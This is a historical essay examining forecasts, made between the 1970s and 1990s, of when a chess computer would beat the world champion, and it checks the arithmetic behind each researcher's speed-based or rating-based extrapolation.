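In Berliner's data, LoTech gained less from extra search depth against HiTech than against shallower versions of itself. At each step from six plies to nine, LoTech scored 14 out of 16 against the version one ply shallower, which corresponds to 338 rating points per ply. Against six-ply HiTech, the same three extra plies raised its score from 4 to 9.5 out of 16, a gain of 257 points in all, or 86 per ply. The gain was 135 points per ply against five-ply HiTech and 164 against seven-ply HiTech.

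HiTech shows the same effect more weakly. From four plies to nine, it gained an average of 237 points per ply against its own shallower versions, but about 180 against LoTech at eight or nine plies. The matches were short, but the pattern is consistent. The averages for HiTech and LoTech in the table include games between the two programs, so they probably overstate the gain less than figures from matches between neighbouring versions do.

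LoTech and HiTech shared a search and part of their evaluation function, so they were much more like each other than like a human player. If gains shrank this much between such similar programs, they could well have been smaller still against people.

The best evidence from human opponents came from two tournaments in 1976. Slate and Atkin entered the same version of Chess 4.5 that had played in 1975, but ran it on a more powerful computer. Frey wrote in *CHESS 4.5* that the games would help to show whether a faster machine made a program play significantly better. In the first tournament, held in California in July, the program beat all five of its opponents, who were rated between 1693 and 1784.

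Slate and Atkin, who had put Chess 4.5's strength at no more than about 1800, were more surprised than anyone when it won all five games. Against opponents averaging about 1740, a player rated 1800 should score 58% per game. If no games were drawn, such a player would win all five only about 7% of the time, while a player rated 2000 would do so about 36% of the time. The program was therefore probably a good deal stronger than Slate and Atkin had believed. But it had previously played no human opponent except Levy, so it had no earlier rating for comparison, and nobody could tell how many of its rating points came from the faster computer.

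A program's rating against humans depended on the time limit as well as on how many positions it could search. Chess 4.5 took about 80 seconds per move in tournaments and about five seconds in five-minute games. That sixteenfold cut is four halvings of thinking time, so by Newborn's rule the program should have been 400 points weaker. Yet in September 1977 its successor, Chess 4.6, beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, rated 2485, in a five-minute game. People seemed to lose more strength than the program did when both had less time, and Frey thought that full-width programs might be better at fast chess than at tournament chess, relative to people.

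An error in the estimated rating gain per doubling of speed would greatly change a forecast. In 1983 Belle was rated 577 points below Fischer's peak. Suppose computer speed doubled every two years. If each doubling added 100 points, a machine like Belle would need to become 55 times as fast to close that gap, which would take less than 12 years. If each doubling added 50 points, it would need to become about 3,000 times as fast, which would take about 23 years.

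## Computer-chess researchers name a date, 1982 to 1995

By the early 1980s researchers had measured how much a program gained from extra speed, and some used the results to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to beat the world champion. Ken Thompson, Raj Reddy and the Deep Thought team extrapolated from speed or search depth. Hans Berliner and David Levy extrapolated from the yearly ratings of the best programs. Their predicted dates ranged from 1992 to 1998. Other researchers distrusted both methods, and some gave dates as late as 2022.

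### How deep a champion would have to search

Thompson first asked how deep a program would have to search to play as well as the champion. In his 2005 interview for the Computer History Museum, he recalled "some really fake-y back of the envelope calculations" from his years with Belle, which suggested that a world-class machine would have to search 12 or 13 plies deep. He said such a machine would compete for the title but might not win.

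Belle searched about eight full plies and had a rating of 2203. Newborn's rule implied that each further ply would add 250 points, which would have put a 12-ply Belle at about 3200, far above any human. Belle needed only 115 to 144 points per ply to reach Bobby Fischer's 2780 at 12 or 13 plies, so Thompson's estimate would still hold if the value of an extra ply fell by about half.

The required depth also implies a search speed. With Belle's branching factor of 5.5, searching four more plies would require 5.5^4, or about 915, times its speed of 160,000 positions per second, which is about 146 million. Five more plies would require about 805 million. If speed doubled every two years from 1980, when Belle reached 160,000, machines would reach these speeds between 2000 and 2005.

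Some programmers thought 13 plies was close to the limit of what any machine could search. James Gillogly, who had drawn one of the first curves of playing strength against computing power, studied the question for his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon. In a newsgroup post, *Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) put the limit for his program, TECH, at about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would take some 400,000 processors working in parallel, and he recalled that the speed of light would prevent additional processors from helping. He had no good estimate of such a program's rating, but he expected it to find tactical ideas "deep enough to look like strategies".

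TECH was a weak player, rated between 1200 and 1400. Adding half an hour to a two-hour time limit raised its rating by 80 points, while Newborn's rule would have predicted a gain of only 32. Gillogly presumed that gains this large would taper off once a program's rating was a few hundred points higher.

In *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Raj Reddy (1988) of Carnegie Mellon expected near-championship play by the early 1990s. He assumed that a champion machine would have to search 12 to 14 plies with an effective branching factor of 5, which gives 5^12 to 5^14 positions per move. His figure of about 3 billion is roughly halfway between the two. At three minutes per move, the machine would have to examine about 16 million positions per second.

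Small changes to these assumptions greatly change the speed needed. The table shows that speed at each depth, using Reddy's factor of 5 and the Deep Thought team's factor of 6.

| Depth in plies | Positions per move, factor 5 | Positions per second, factor 5 | Positions per second, factor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 244 million | 1.4 million | 12 million |
| 13 | 1.2 billion | 6.8 million | 73 million |
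| 14 | 6.1 billion | 34 million | 435 million |

The slowest and fastest of these machines differ by a factor of more than 300, or over eight doublings of speed.

Reddy's method also undercounts the positions a program must examine to reach a given depth. Belle could examine about 29 million positions in three minutes, which should have been enough for between 10 and 11 plies if each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by 5, but Thompson remembered it reaching eight. Part of the difference is probably quiescence search, which uses up positions without adding a full ply. Scaling up from the eight plies Thompson remembered gives 146 million positions per second for 12 plies, about a hundred times what Reddy's method gives.

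His date was more reasonable than his speed. Deep Thought had examined 750,000 positions per second since August 1988, so reaching 16 million by the early 1990s required 4.4 more doublings, or about one a year. Chess hardware had recently improved faster than that. The students who built Deep Thought started in 1986 with a machine that examined 50,000 positions per second, and made their machines 15 times as fast in about two years.

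### The Deep Thought team's 3400

In the October 1990 issue of Scientific American, Hsu and colleagues published the most ambitious of the speed forecasts. Their computer, Deep Thought, had an American rating of 2552 but had performed above 2600 since reaching its current speed. Three of the team had moved to IBM, where they were designing a successor that would examine a billion positions per second. They expected it to play its first game in 1992.

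The extra speed was to come from a new chip and from using many of them together. Feng-hsiung Hsu was designing a chip that would search at least three million moves per second, about four times as fast as Deep Thought. The machine would combine 1,000 of these chips. The team estimated that this would make it at least 300 times as fast as a single chip, which comes to at least 900 million positions per second.

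They calculated the new machine's rating from two figures, a sixfold increase in work for each ply and a gain of 200 points per ply. The steps are

increase in speed = 1,000,000,000 / 750,000 ≈ 1,333

extra depth = log 1,333 / log 6 ≈ 4.0 plies

rating gain = 4.0 × 200 ≈ 800 points

new rating = 2600 + 800 = 3400

Starting from the official rating of 2552 would have given about 3350. The team noted that 3400 was 500 points above Kasparov's record, which puts his record at about 2900 on the American scale. With that lead, the machine should score 95% against him.

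The figure of 200 points per ply agreed well with the experiments on Belle and HiTech. But in those experiments computers played each other at nine plies or fewer, and the new machine would search 14 or 15 plies against Kasparov.

The team's stated prediction was much more cautious than their arithmetic. They made the figure of 3400 conditional on the observed relation between speed and strength continuing to hold. They believed that speed alone would allow the machine "to mount a serious challenge to the world champion", and that other planned improvements would enable it to win, perhaps as soon as 1992. By their own account, Deep Thought judged positions less well than the best commercial chess computers, so there was room for such improvements.

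Kasparov accepted that a machine examining a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters. "But not Karpov and me!" he added, referring to Anatoly Karpov, the former champion he was about to play for the title. He argued that the best players could prepare for a machine and exploit its weaknesses.

### Crush or merely threaten?

The French edition of the magazine, Pour la science, printed the article with a commentary by Pierre Nolot, a computer-chess expert. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated the commentary for an internet newsgroup. Nolot objected that the team's figures did not match their conclusion. If the machine were rated 3400 and Kasparov 2800, he wrote, it would score about 24 points in a 25-game match (the Elo formula gives 24.2). He argued that the team should therefore have said that the machine would destroy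 Kasparov, not that it would threaten him.

Hsu replied in the newsgroup two days later that the figure of 3400 was "just calculated from simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version made the team's reservations about it fairly obvious.

Nolot was right that the two claims were inconsistent, and Hsu's answer more or less conceded this. But the team's cautious claim did not require a rating of 3400. To match Kasparov at 2900, the new machine needed only 300 more points from its four extra plies, or 75 points per ply. The value of a ply could fall by more than 60% and the machine would still match him.

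Another forecast from about the same time included a discount of this kind in the calculation. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, considered how strong a machine researchers could build within five years of 1990, starting from Deep Thought at roughly 500,000 positions per second. If speed doubled every year, better chips would make each processor about 30 times as fast. Using 1,000 processors would multiply the machine's speed by another 250. The result was 3.75 billion positions per second, nearly four times the speed IBM was planning.

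Robinson then assumed that, above a rating of 2500, each doubling of speed would add only 40 points, a figure he called a naive extrapolation of Thompson's results. A 7,500-fold increase in speed is 12.9 doublings, which would add about 515 points and give the machine a rating near 3000. At the Deep Thought team's figure of 200 points per ply, or 77 per doubling, the rating would have been close to 3500.

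At 40 points per doubling, IBM's planned machine would be rated about 3015 and would score 66% against a player rated 2900. A rating of 3015 fits the description of a serious challenge much better than 3400 does. Robinson was still wary, writing that the processors would need to communicate much faster and that the deep positional play of the best humans might defeat such an unbalanced program. He also warned against the overconfidence that had led other computer scientists to lose their bets with Levy.

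These forecasts differed widely on how fast a machine would have to be to equal the champion. Reddy stated a speed, and the other speeds in the table follow from each forecaster's assumptions, with the champion rated 2900 for the last two.

| Forecaster | Assumption | Speed needed, in positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 12 to 13 plies, scaled up from Belle | 146 million to 805 million |
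| Reddy | 12 to 14 plies, branching factor of 5 | 16 million |
| Hsu and colleagues | 200 points per ply from 2600 | 11 million |
| Robinson | 40 points per doubling from 2500 | 512 million |

The highest figure is about 73 times the lowest. If speed doubled every two years, machines would reach the highest more than 12 years after the lowest. The forecasters who expected a champion machine in the early 1990s avoided some of this uncertainty by assuming very rapid growth in speed. The Deep Thought team, for example, planned to build a machine almost a hundred times as fast as their own straight-line projection required.

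Nolot also thought that tactics decided games between weak players but that strategy mattered much more at the top. He considered Deep Thought's strategy worthless and expected it to be no better in 1992. He wrote that Kasparov had much more to fear from the young grandmasters Vassily Ivanchuk and Boris Gelfand.

Jean-Marc Alliot, who translated the commentary, disagreed. He accepted that chess was more than tactics and that computers lacked strategy, but he did not think this would save the champion from defeat. To beat Deep Thought in two or three years' time, a human would have to play a good strategic game without tactical mistakes, because the machine would exploit the first one. Few games, even in world championships, were free of such mistakes.

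This was a better argument than Nolot's, because it did not require a machine to match the champion in every part of the game. It also explained why extra depth might keep helping against people. But it included no rate of improvement, so no one could use it to tell whether the machine would need two years or ten.

### Extrapolating from year to year

Berliner based his forecast on ratings, not speed. He estimated that the best programs were gaining 45 rating points a year, and concluded that one would reach the champion's level in 1998. Ray Kurzweil later drew on both this forecast and Reddy's.

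The ratings of the best machines support Berliner's rate. MacHack-6 reached about 1500 in 1966 and Deep Thought reached 2552 in 1990, a gain of 1,052 points in 24 years, or about 44 a year. A machine that started at Deep Thought's rating and gained 45 points a year would reach 2900 early in 1998. One that started at Belle's 1983 rating of 2203 and improved at the same rate would reach 2878 in 1998, which is almost exactly a FIDE rating of 2800 on today's conversion.

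But the programs improved much faster after 1974. According to Levy's figures, the best ones gained about 100 points in the eight years to 1974, when they were rated just above 1600, and then nearly 60 points a year until 1990. A forecaster who used only the later years would have expected a machine to reach 2900 in 1996.

Levy (1986) took up the question in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. According to Phelps and Whitley (1993), in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a later book shows how he made his forecast. He plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to the world champion's level, which gave a date of 1994.

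His date was four years earlier than Berliner's, a gap that a different starting year could easily produce. The calendar forecasts were still much closer together than the speeds in the table above, because Levy and Berliner did not have to estimate how much an extra ply helped against people.

Levy did not trust the line on his graph. At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, a survey asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than the graph predicted. Hsu answered 1994, but by the following year his team was suggesting 1992.

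The median answer was about 2000 and the average was 2005, leaving out those who said it would never happen, such as the computer scientist David Cahlander. Most respondents therefore expected a longer wait than either Levy's or Berliner's trend implied, even though many of them worked on the programs whose ratings made up those trends.

Levy published two more articles on the subject in the association's journal, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists as *Extrapolation and Speculation* (1995) and *Crystal Balls* (1997). In the second, published after Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one based on positions per second and the other on yearly improvement in playing strength.

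### Researchers who expected a longer wait

Some researchers accepted that machines were getting faster but doubted that speed would be enough. Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta predicted at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Sydney that conventional methods would fail to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come" (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). He said it was still easy to set up a position that a computer did not understand at all, "even if you sped the machine up 1000-fold", which was the increase the Deep Thought team was planning.

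Such positions certainly existed, but to win a match with them, a human player would have to reach them in real games and avoid tactical mistakes along the way. Against Deep Thought in 1989, Levy had reached such positions but made tactical mistakes.

Tony Marsland, also at Alberta, expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years, by 2001, and a 12-game match within 25, by 2016. He based this on expected improvements in the speed and memory of low-cost computers, so he was not counting on a company to pay for a machine with 1,000 special chips. He thought the first defeats would come from lapses of concentration.

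Predictions depended on whether the computer had to win a single game or a match. In the newsgroup discussion in March 1993, Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, while Roy Eassa guessed 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also guessed 1996 for a game but doubted there would ever be a match, because a champion who had lost a game to a machine would have no reason to risk one.

Robert Hyatt, co-author of Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the 1989 survey and confirmed that he took the question to mean a match. By 1993 he had moved his date to between 2010 and 2020 because of a problem he had been working on for a couple of years, how to evaluate an isolated passed pawn. No enemy pawn can stop such a pawn from advancing, but no pawn of its own side can protect it. In some games it wins, and in others the opponent surrounds and captures it.

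Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not. To calculate this, it would have had to search far enough ahead to create the pawn, move every piece on both sides to its best square and see the result. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had created an isolated passed pawn in a solid position, then tied up its pieces defending it and was lucky to draw. Hyatt doubted that IBM's machine would reach 14 plies, but he expected its tactics to be nearly overwhelming if it did. He thought players like Kasparov and Karpov might still survive them, in which case general rules about passed pawns would not be good enough.

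Hyatt had found a real weakness in the programs, but he did not estimate how far it lowered their ratings. He also put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. At Berliner's rate of 45 points a year, a machine would close that gap in four and a half to seven years, by 1997 to 2000. To justify a date after 2010, Hyatt needed to show that progress was about to slow sharply, and a weakness involving one kind of pawn was not enough evidence of that.

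Speed calculations could also give pessimistic answers for modest machines. Another participant, Paul Hsieh, had suggested that a commercial program on a new Pentium computer might beat Kasparov. Richard Title calculated that the Pentium would be about four times as fast as the computers then in use, a gain of less than one ply. At 200 rating points per ply, that would raise a program rated 2400 to 2600 at best. He was more hopeful about a top commercial program running on a machine with 1,000 processors.

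Alejandro López-Ortiz, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, pointed out in *Computer Chess* (1993) that in 1958, 1968 and 1978 researchers had expected success within ten years, and had been wrong each time. A colleague had joked that forty years of research had only reduced the forecast from "sometime in the next decade" to "in the next three years".

He predicted that the next version of Deep Thought would be ready by late 1994 and would beat all but the top ten or fifteen players. By 1998 it would be as good as the top three. In the following decade it would beat a player of Kasparov's strength, but by then the champion would probably be someone stronger. He predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 2022, which he noted was 70 years after the first forecast of "sometime in the next decade".

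The repeated failures were a good reason to distrust dates named without measurements, but a weaker reason to distrust Berliner or Levy, who could extrapolate from decades of ratings. López-Ortiz himself relied on judgement, since he gave no rate of improvement for either machines or people.

López-Ortiz's last date fits badly with his prediction for 1998. The best human players improve slowly. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, in 2014, was only 31 points above Kasparov's. If the champion was 100 points ahead of the third-best player in 1998 and then improved by another 31, a machine level with the third-best player that year would have 131 points to gain. At 45 points a year, that would take about three years, but López-Ortiz allowed up to 24.

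## What Kurzweil and Moravec predicted

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who wrote about the future of computing, brought Berliner's and Reddy's forecasts to a wider public. He drew on both men's work, added his own calculation, and published forecasts in 1990 and 1992. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also used the progress of chess machines as evidence about the future of computers, but he made his main argument about chess after Deep Blue had won.

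### Kurzweil's hardware calculation

In The Age of Intelligent Machines (1990), Kurzweil estimated how long faster hardware would take to produce a champion. He assumed that looking one move further ahead takes eight times as much computing and that computers double in speed every 18 months. Eight is three doublings, so machines would gain one move of depth every 4.5 years. He thought they needed between 2 and 12 more moves to reach the champion's level:

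shortest wait = 2 × 4.5 = 9 years

longest wait = 12 × 4.5 = 54 years

Counting from 1990, a computer would become champion at some point between 1999 and 2044.

Kurzweil apparently used "move" to mean one ply, since he later applied the factor of eight to "each additional move or countermove". Eight is higher than the 5.5 that Condon and Thompson used for Belle or the 6 that the Deep Thought team used. But a factor of 6 would only have shortened the range to between 8 and 47 years. The range was so wide because he was unsure how many more plies a champion machine needed.

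He could have narrowed his range with the rating experiments. In 1990 Deep Thought had an American rating of 2552, about 350 points below Kasparov's record on the same scale. If two more plies were enough to close that gap, each was worth about 175 points, a little less than the experiments had found. If it took twelve, each was worth only 29. The long end of his range required the value of a ply to fall by about 85% from the 200 points that the Deep Thought team assumed. At 200 points per ply, the machine needed 1.7 more plies. At 4.5 years per ply, it would have reached Kasparov's record near the end of 1997.

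Kurzweil did not make this conversion. He reported Berliner's predicted date of 1998, which was based on the yearly gain in ratings, and then guessed that a computer would be champion "by the year 2000". The year 2000 is at the very start of the range from his hardware calculation, so Berliner's trend probably influenced his guess more than the calculation did.

### Why he preferred depth to chess knowledge

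Kurzweil thought programmers should use extra computing power to search deeper instead of judging each position more carefully. Kurzweil (1992) explained why in *A Formula for Intelligence*, a column for Library Journal, arguing that a program needed only minimax, the rule Shannon had described in 1950.

If the program could follow every line to the end of the game, it would play perfectly without knowing anything about chess except the rules. Kurzweil calculated that its first move would take about 40 billion years. That is roughly the time a machine would need to examine 30 moves with eight choices at each, at a billion sequences per second:

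8^30 / 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 seconds ≈ 39 billion years

A real program needs an evaluation function, and Kurzweil wrote that simple methods, such as counting ten points for a queen and five for a rook, "do quite nicely".

Kurzweil sorted problems into three levels. A computer can analyse a level 1 problem, such as tic-tac-toe, completely. It cannot do this for a level 2 problem, but a deep search with a simple scoring formula is enough to match most or all people. A level 3 problem, which for him included the board game Go, also requires a sophisticated judgement of the position at the end of each line of moves. He put chess at level 2. People play it mostly by recognising patterns, which he described as using a level 3 technique on a level 2 problem, so a machine did not need to copy them.

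According to Kurzweil's figures, a program searches one ply less deeply if its scoring formula takes eight times as long to calculate. The slower formula is worth using only if it adds more strength than that ply would. Searching deeper also has a practical advantage, because a faster computer can do it without new ideas from the programmer.

The experiment with HiTech and LoTech partly supports Kurzweil, since LoTech made up for its missing knowledge by searching one or two plies deeper. But at his factor of eight per ply, the deeper search would require 8 to 64 times as much computing, and even LoTech did more than count pieces. Kurzweil was right that search would succeed at chess, but the experiment does not support the idea that counting pieces was the best way to use search.

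### The date implied by the 1992 column

In the column, Kurzweil also made a much more precise forecast than the book's hardware calculation, although he did not state a year. He wrote that computers had been gaining "a remarkably consistent 45 points each year", which was Berliner's rate. They had reached about 2600, which only a few dozen people exceeded, and the world champion was at 2800. He concluded that computers would overtake all human players within a few years.

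The missing date follows from the formula for a calendar trend. The column appeared in September 1992, or about 1992.7, so the crossing comes at

1992.7 + (2800 − 2600) / 45 = 1992.7 + 4.4 = 1997.1

The crossing falls in early 1997, about three months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. If Kurzweil took his ratings from the start of 1992, it moves to mid-1996.

The date is imprecise because he did not say which rating scale he used. His figure of 2600 is close to Deep Thought's performance on the American scale, while 2800 is close to Kasparov's rating on the FIDE scale. If he mixed the two, he understated the gap. Under today's conversion, 2800 FIDE is 2876 on the American scale, which leaves a gap of 276 points. At 45 points a year, machines would close it in 6.1 years, late in 1998.

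A different rate would also change the result. The best programs had gained nearly 60 points a year between 1974 and 1990. At that rate, a 200-point gap would close early in 1996. These choices move the date by less than three years in all, mainly because machines were already close to the champion's rating. An error of 15 points a year would have shifted a forecast made in 1974 far more, because the gap was then over 1,000 points.

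Kurzweil attributed the trend to the exponential growth of computing power, which should increase search depth at a steady rate. His figures of one ply every 4.5 years and 45 points a year imply about 203 points per ply, close to the results for Belle and HiTech.

However, the speed of the best chess machines had not grown steadily. Chess 4.7 examined about 3,600 positions per second in 1978 and Deep Thought examined 750,000 in 1988, so speed doubled every 16 months on average. From Belle in 1980 to Deep Thought, it doubled only every 43 months. Programmers also improved the software during these years, which the experiments on depth did not take into account. The close agreement between Kurzweil's figures was therefore partly a coincidence.

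### How Kurzweil later described the forecast

After Deep Blue's victory, Kurzweil gave a different account of how he had made his prediction. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), published in Partisan Review, he recalled that in his book he had considered how many moves ahead a player must look to become world champion. He had then calculated from "the speed of special purpose computers" that a computer would take the title in 1998. He called this "overly conservative by one year".

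The book's chapter on chess does not contain this calculation. Its estimate from hardware spanned 45 years, its date of 1998 was Berliner's, and Kurzweil's own guess was by 2000. In his retelling, Kurzweil attached Berliner's date to his own method, and so credited the speed trend with the calendar trend's success.

A forecaster could have derived a date near 1998 from the speed of special-purpose machines. If speed doubled every 18 months from Deep Thought's level in August 1988, a machine would reach Reddy's 16 million positions per second in early 1995 and 146 million, the lower of the speeds implied by Thompson's estimate, around the start of 2000. To get a single year, the forecaster would still have had to choose between these speeds, and nothing in the chapter suggests that Kurzweil did so.

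His later account of hardware would not have produced 1998 either. He told the symposium that computing power doubled every three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. If it doubled every year, the factor of eight needed for each extra move would take three years. The 2 to 12 extra moves would then take 6 to 36 years, and the range in his book would become 1996 to 2026.

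The printed text also dates the book to 1980, ten years too early, perhaps because of a transcription error. A reader who relied on that date would think Kurzweil had forecast the result 17 years ahead instead of seven.

Other writers have repeated the simpler version. *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, a web page that compares old predictions with what happened, attributes to Kurzweil in 1990 the words "By 1998, a computer will defeat the world chess champion." His actual guess was less precise but also correct, since a computer beat the champion in 1997, before his deadline. He deserves credit for trusting Berliner's trend when many experts expected a longer wait.

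### Moravec's writings before 1997

Before May 1997, Moravec seems never to have published a forecast of when a computer would beat the world chess champion. His predictions were about how much computing power machines would need to match people in general.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers in artificial intelligence laboratories were about a million times too weak. For one estimate, he reckoned that the human visual system performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations per second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard laboratory computer of the time, took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

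He thought this gap could close in ten years. A thousand dollars would buy a small computer not much weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by a factor of 10 in the five after that, so in 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a million such machines.

John McCarthy, who was then waiting for the result of his bet with Levy, disagreed with the essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that even a billion times the existing power might not be enough without better ideas. He also thought that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Later progress in computer chess supported Moravec's view, because the main ideas behind full-width search were already in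 use in 1976 and much of the later improvement came from running them on faster machines.

Moravec mentioned chess only briefly at this stage. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the 1978 version of a related essay, Moravec (1976) reported that chess programs regularly played at a good amateur level. He also noted that the Northwestern program had won the Minnesota Open in 1977 on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. Newborn derived his rule from this kind of evidence a year later, but Moravec did not extrapolate from it.

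Moravec wrote that if software kept up with hardware, machines that could think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. This was not a forecast for chess, since a machine that thought as well as an ordinary person would not be world champion. The best-known forecast from his book Mind Children (1988), that a personal computer would have the power of a human brain in about forty years, was also not specific to chess.

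In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described two desk-sized computers built at Carnegie Mellon that played chess at grandmaster level, among the top 100 players in the world. He contrasted them with robots, which could hardly find and move the pieces on a normal board. He suggested that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people were not very good at it. He predicted reptile-like robots between 2000 and 2010 and robots that could reason by 2040, but gave no date for chess, where machines were much closer to success.

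### A rating graph drawn after the match

Moravec's *Robot* (1998) includes a graph of computer-chess ratings rising from 800 in the mid-1950s to over 2700 in 1997, which he labelled world-champion level. Ratings therefore rose about 1,900 points in 40 years, or 48 a year, close to Berliner's 45. Moravec wrote that the number of move sequences machines could explore increased ten-million-fold over the same period. That is just over 23 doublings, so the machines gained about 82 points per doubling.

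Moravec's figure is close to the 88 points per doubling in Thompson's second experiment and the 79 for HiTech. But it includes four decades of software improvements, while the software in the experiments stayed the same. If better software accounted for a third of the gain, speed alone would have added only 54 points per doubling.

The early part of Moravec's graph is also unreliable. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, used the graph in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) to measure how long machines took to progress from beginner to champion, but could not find the sources of Moravec's numbers. It read the first point as a machine rated about 800 in 1957. Another graph, from 2002, showed a machine rated over 1000 around 1950, also without a source.

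The 1957 machine was probably the program that Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM, usually described as the first complete chess program. Moravec wrote that it "played atrociously". The rating of 800 may simply reflect that judgement, since it is a common estimate for a human beginner.

Moravec drew the graph after the match, so it is not a forecast. The table shows what similar lines would have predicted if drawn earlier. Each line starts at a rating of 800 in 1957, passes through the rating of a leading program in a later year, and extends to 2876, the American equivalent of 2800 FIDE.

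| Later year | Program's rating | Points gained per year since 1957 | Year the line reaches 2876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1600 | 47 | 2001 |
| 1977 | 2070 | 64 | 1990 |
| 1983 | 2203 | 54 | 1995 |
| 1990 | 2552 | 53 | 1996 |

The predicted date moves by 11 years between 1974 and 1977, mostly because Northwestern's program improved so much on its new computer. By 1983 the prediction has settled near the correct date, and the doubtful starting point has little effect. If the 1957 program had deserved a rating of 1100, the line through Deep Thought's rating in 1990 would reach the champion in 1997 instead of 1996.

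### Deep Blue as one-thirtieth of a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also used the 1997 match to defend his estimate of the brain's computing power. He measured power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points ten times a second. A computer-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so

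retina = 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives it 100 million MIPS.

For Deep Blue, he started from its 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so an ordinary computer would need

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 trillion instructions per second ≈ 3 million MIPS

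to do the same work. This applied only while Deep Blue was playing chess. Apart from its chess chips, it had a general-purpose power of only about 1,000 MIPS.

On these figures, Deep Blue had about 1/30 of the power of a human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, and hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue were applying similar amounts of useful computing to the game. Since they had also played at a similar level, Moravec concluded that the match supported his estimate of the brain's power.

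The support is weak because Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He obtained 1/30 by dividing one estimate by the other and then judged the answer plausible, but other answers would have seemed plausible too. According to Moravec, people do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is under one part in 100 trillion of the brain's supposed power. He assumed that the brain is fully efficient at seeing, which evolution has refined. Its efficiency at chess could lie almost anywhere between these two levels.

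Moravec's estimate for the brain had also changed. In *The Universal Robot*, he gave the retina the same billion computations per second but put the whole brain at ten trillion, or about 10 million MIPS. By that estimate, Deep Blue had almost a third of the brain's computing power.

Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson both commented on the 1998 paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Sandberg preferred to compare the brain and retina by number of neurons, which made the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. A smaller ratio lowers the estimate for the brain, to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. His second method, which counted signals between groups of cells in the brain's outer layer, gave 10 billion MIPS.

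| Basis of the estimate | Brain's power in MIPS | Deep Blue's power as a share of the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 1 million to 10 million | 3 times to 1/3 |
| Moravec's estimate in 1991 | 10 million | 1/3 |
| Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 million | 1/33 |
| Signals between groups of brain cells | 10 billion | 1/3,300 |

Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because one large neuron could do the work of many small ones. He acknowledged that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, which would make his estimate too high or too low. The result of the chess match could not settle the matter, because for every row of the table some efficiency would make Kasparov and Deep Blue equal, although in the first row it might have to be greater than one.

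For the same reason, the argument could not have predicted the date of the match. Suppose a forecaster had known the brain's power to be 100 million MIPS and assumed that a champion used all of it. The machine would have needed about 6 billion positions per second, 31 times Deep Blue's speed. At one doubling every 18 months, that speed would have arrived seven and a half years after Deep Blue. If the forecaster had instead assumed an efficiency of one part in 1,000, the machine would have needed 6 million positions per second, only eight times Deep Thought's speed.

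The computing power needed for champion-level chess also depends on the program. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that better chess software is worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. With that software, a machine as strong as Deep Blue could have run on 3,000 to 30,000 MIPS, or between 1/30,000 and 1/3,000 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Better software doesn't change how efficiently Kasparov played, so Deep Blue's power was a poor measure of how much of his brain he was using.

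Chess better supports Moravec's broader claim that progress in artificial intelligence follows the computing power available to researchers. In *Power and Presence*, an online version of the chapter in *Robot*, Moravec (1998) described a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but researchers bought smaller ones, so a typical program still had only about 1 MIPS. Chess was the most visible exception, because computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers for publicity and engineers built special hardware. Chess programs improved enormously during those years, much more than robots and vision systems did.

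Hanson objected that this comparison might reflect which problems researchers had chosen. Many had avoided chess, speech and image recognition because these fields seemed to depend on computer speed. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help much. Moravec answered that such researchers had underestimated the computing behind unconscious human skills. He still expected computing power to determine the pace of progress, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of it.

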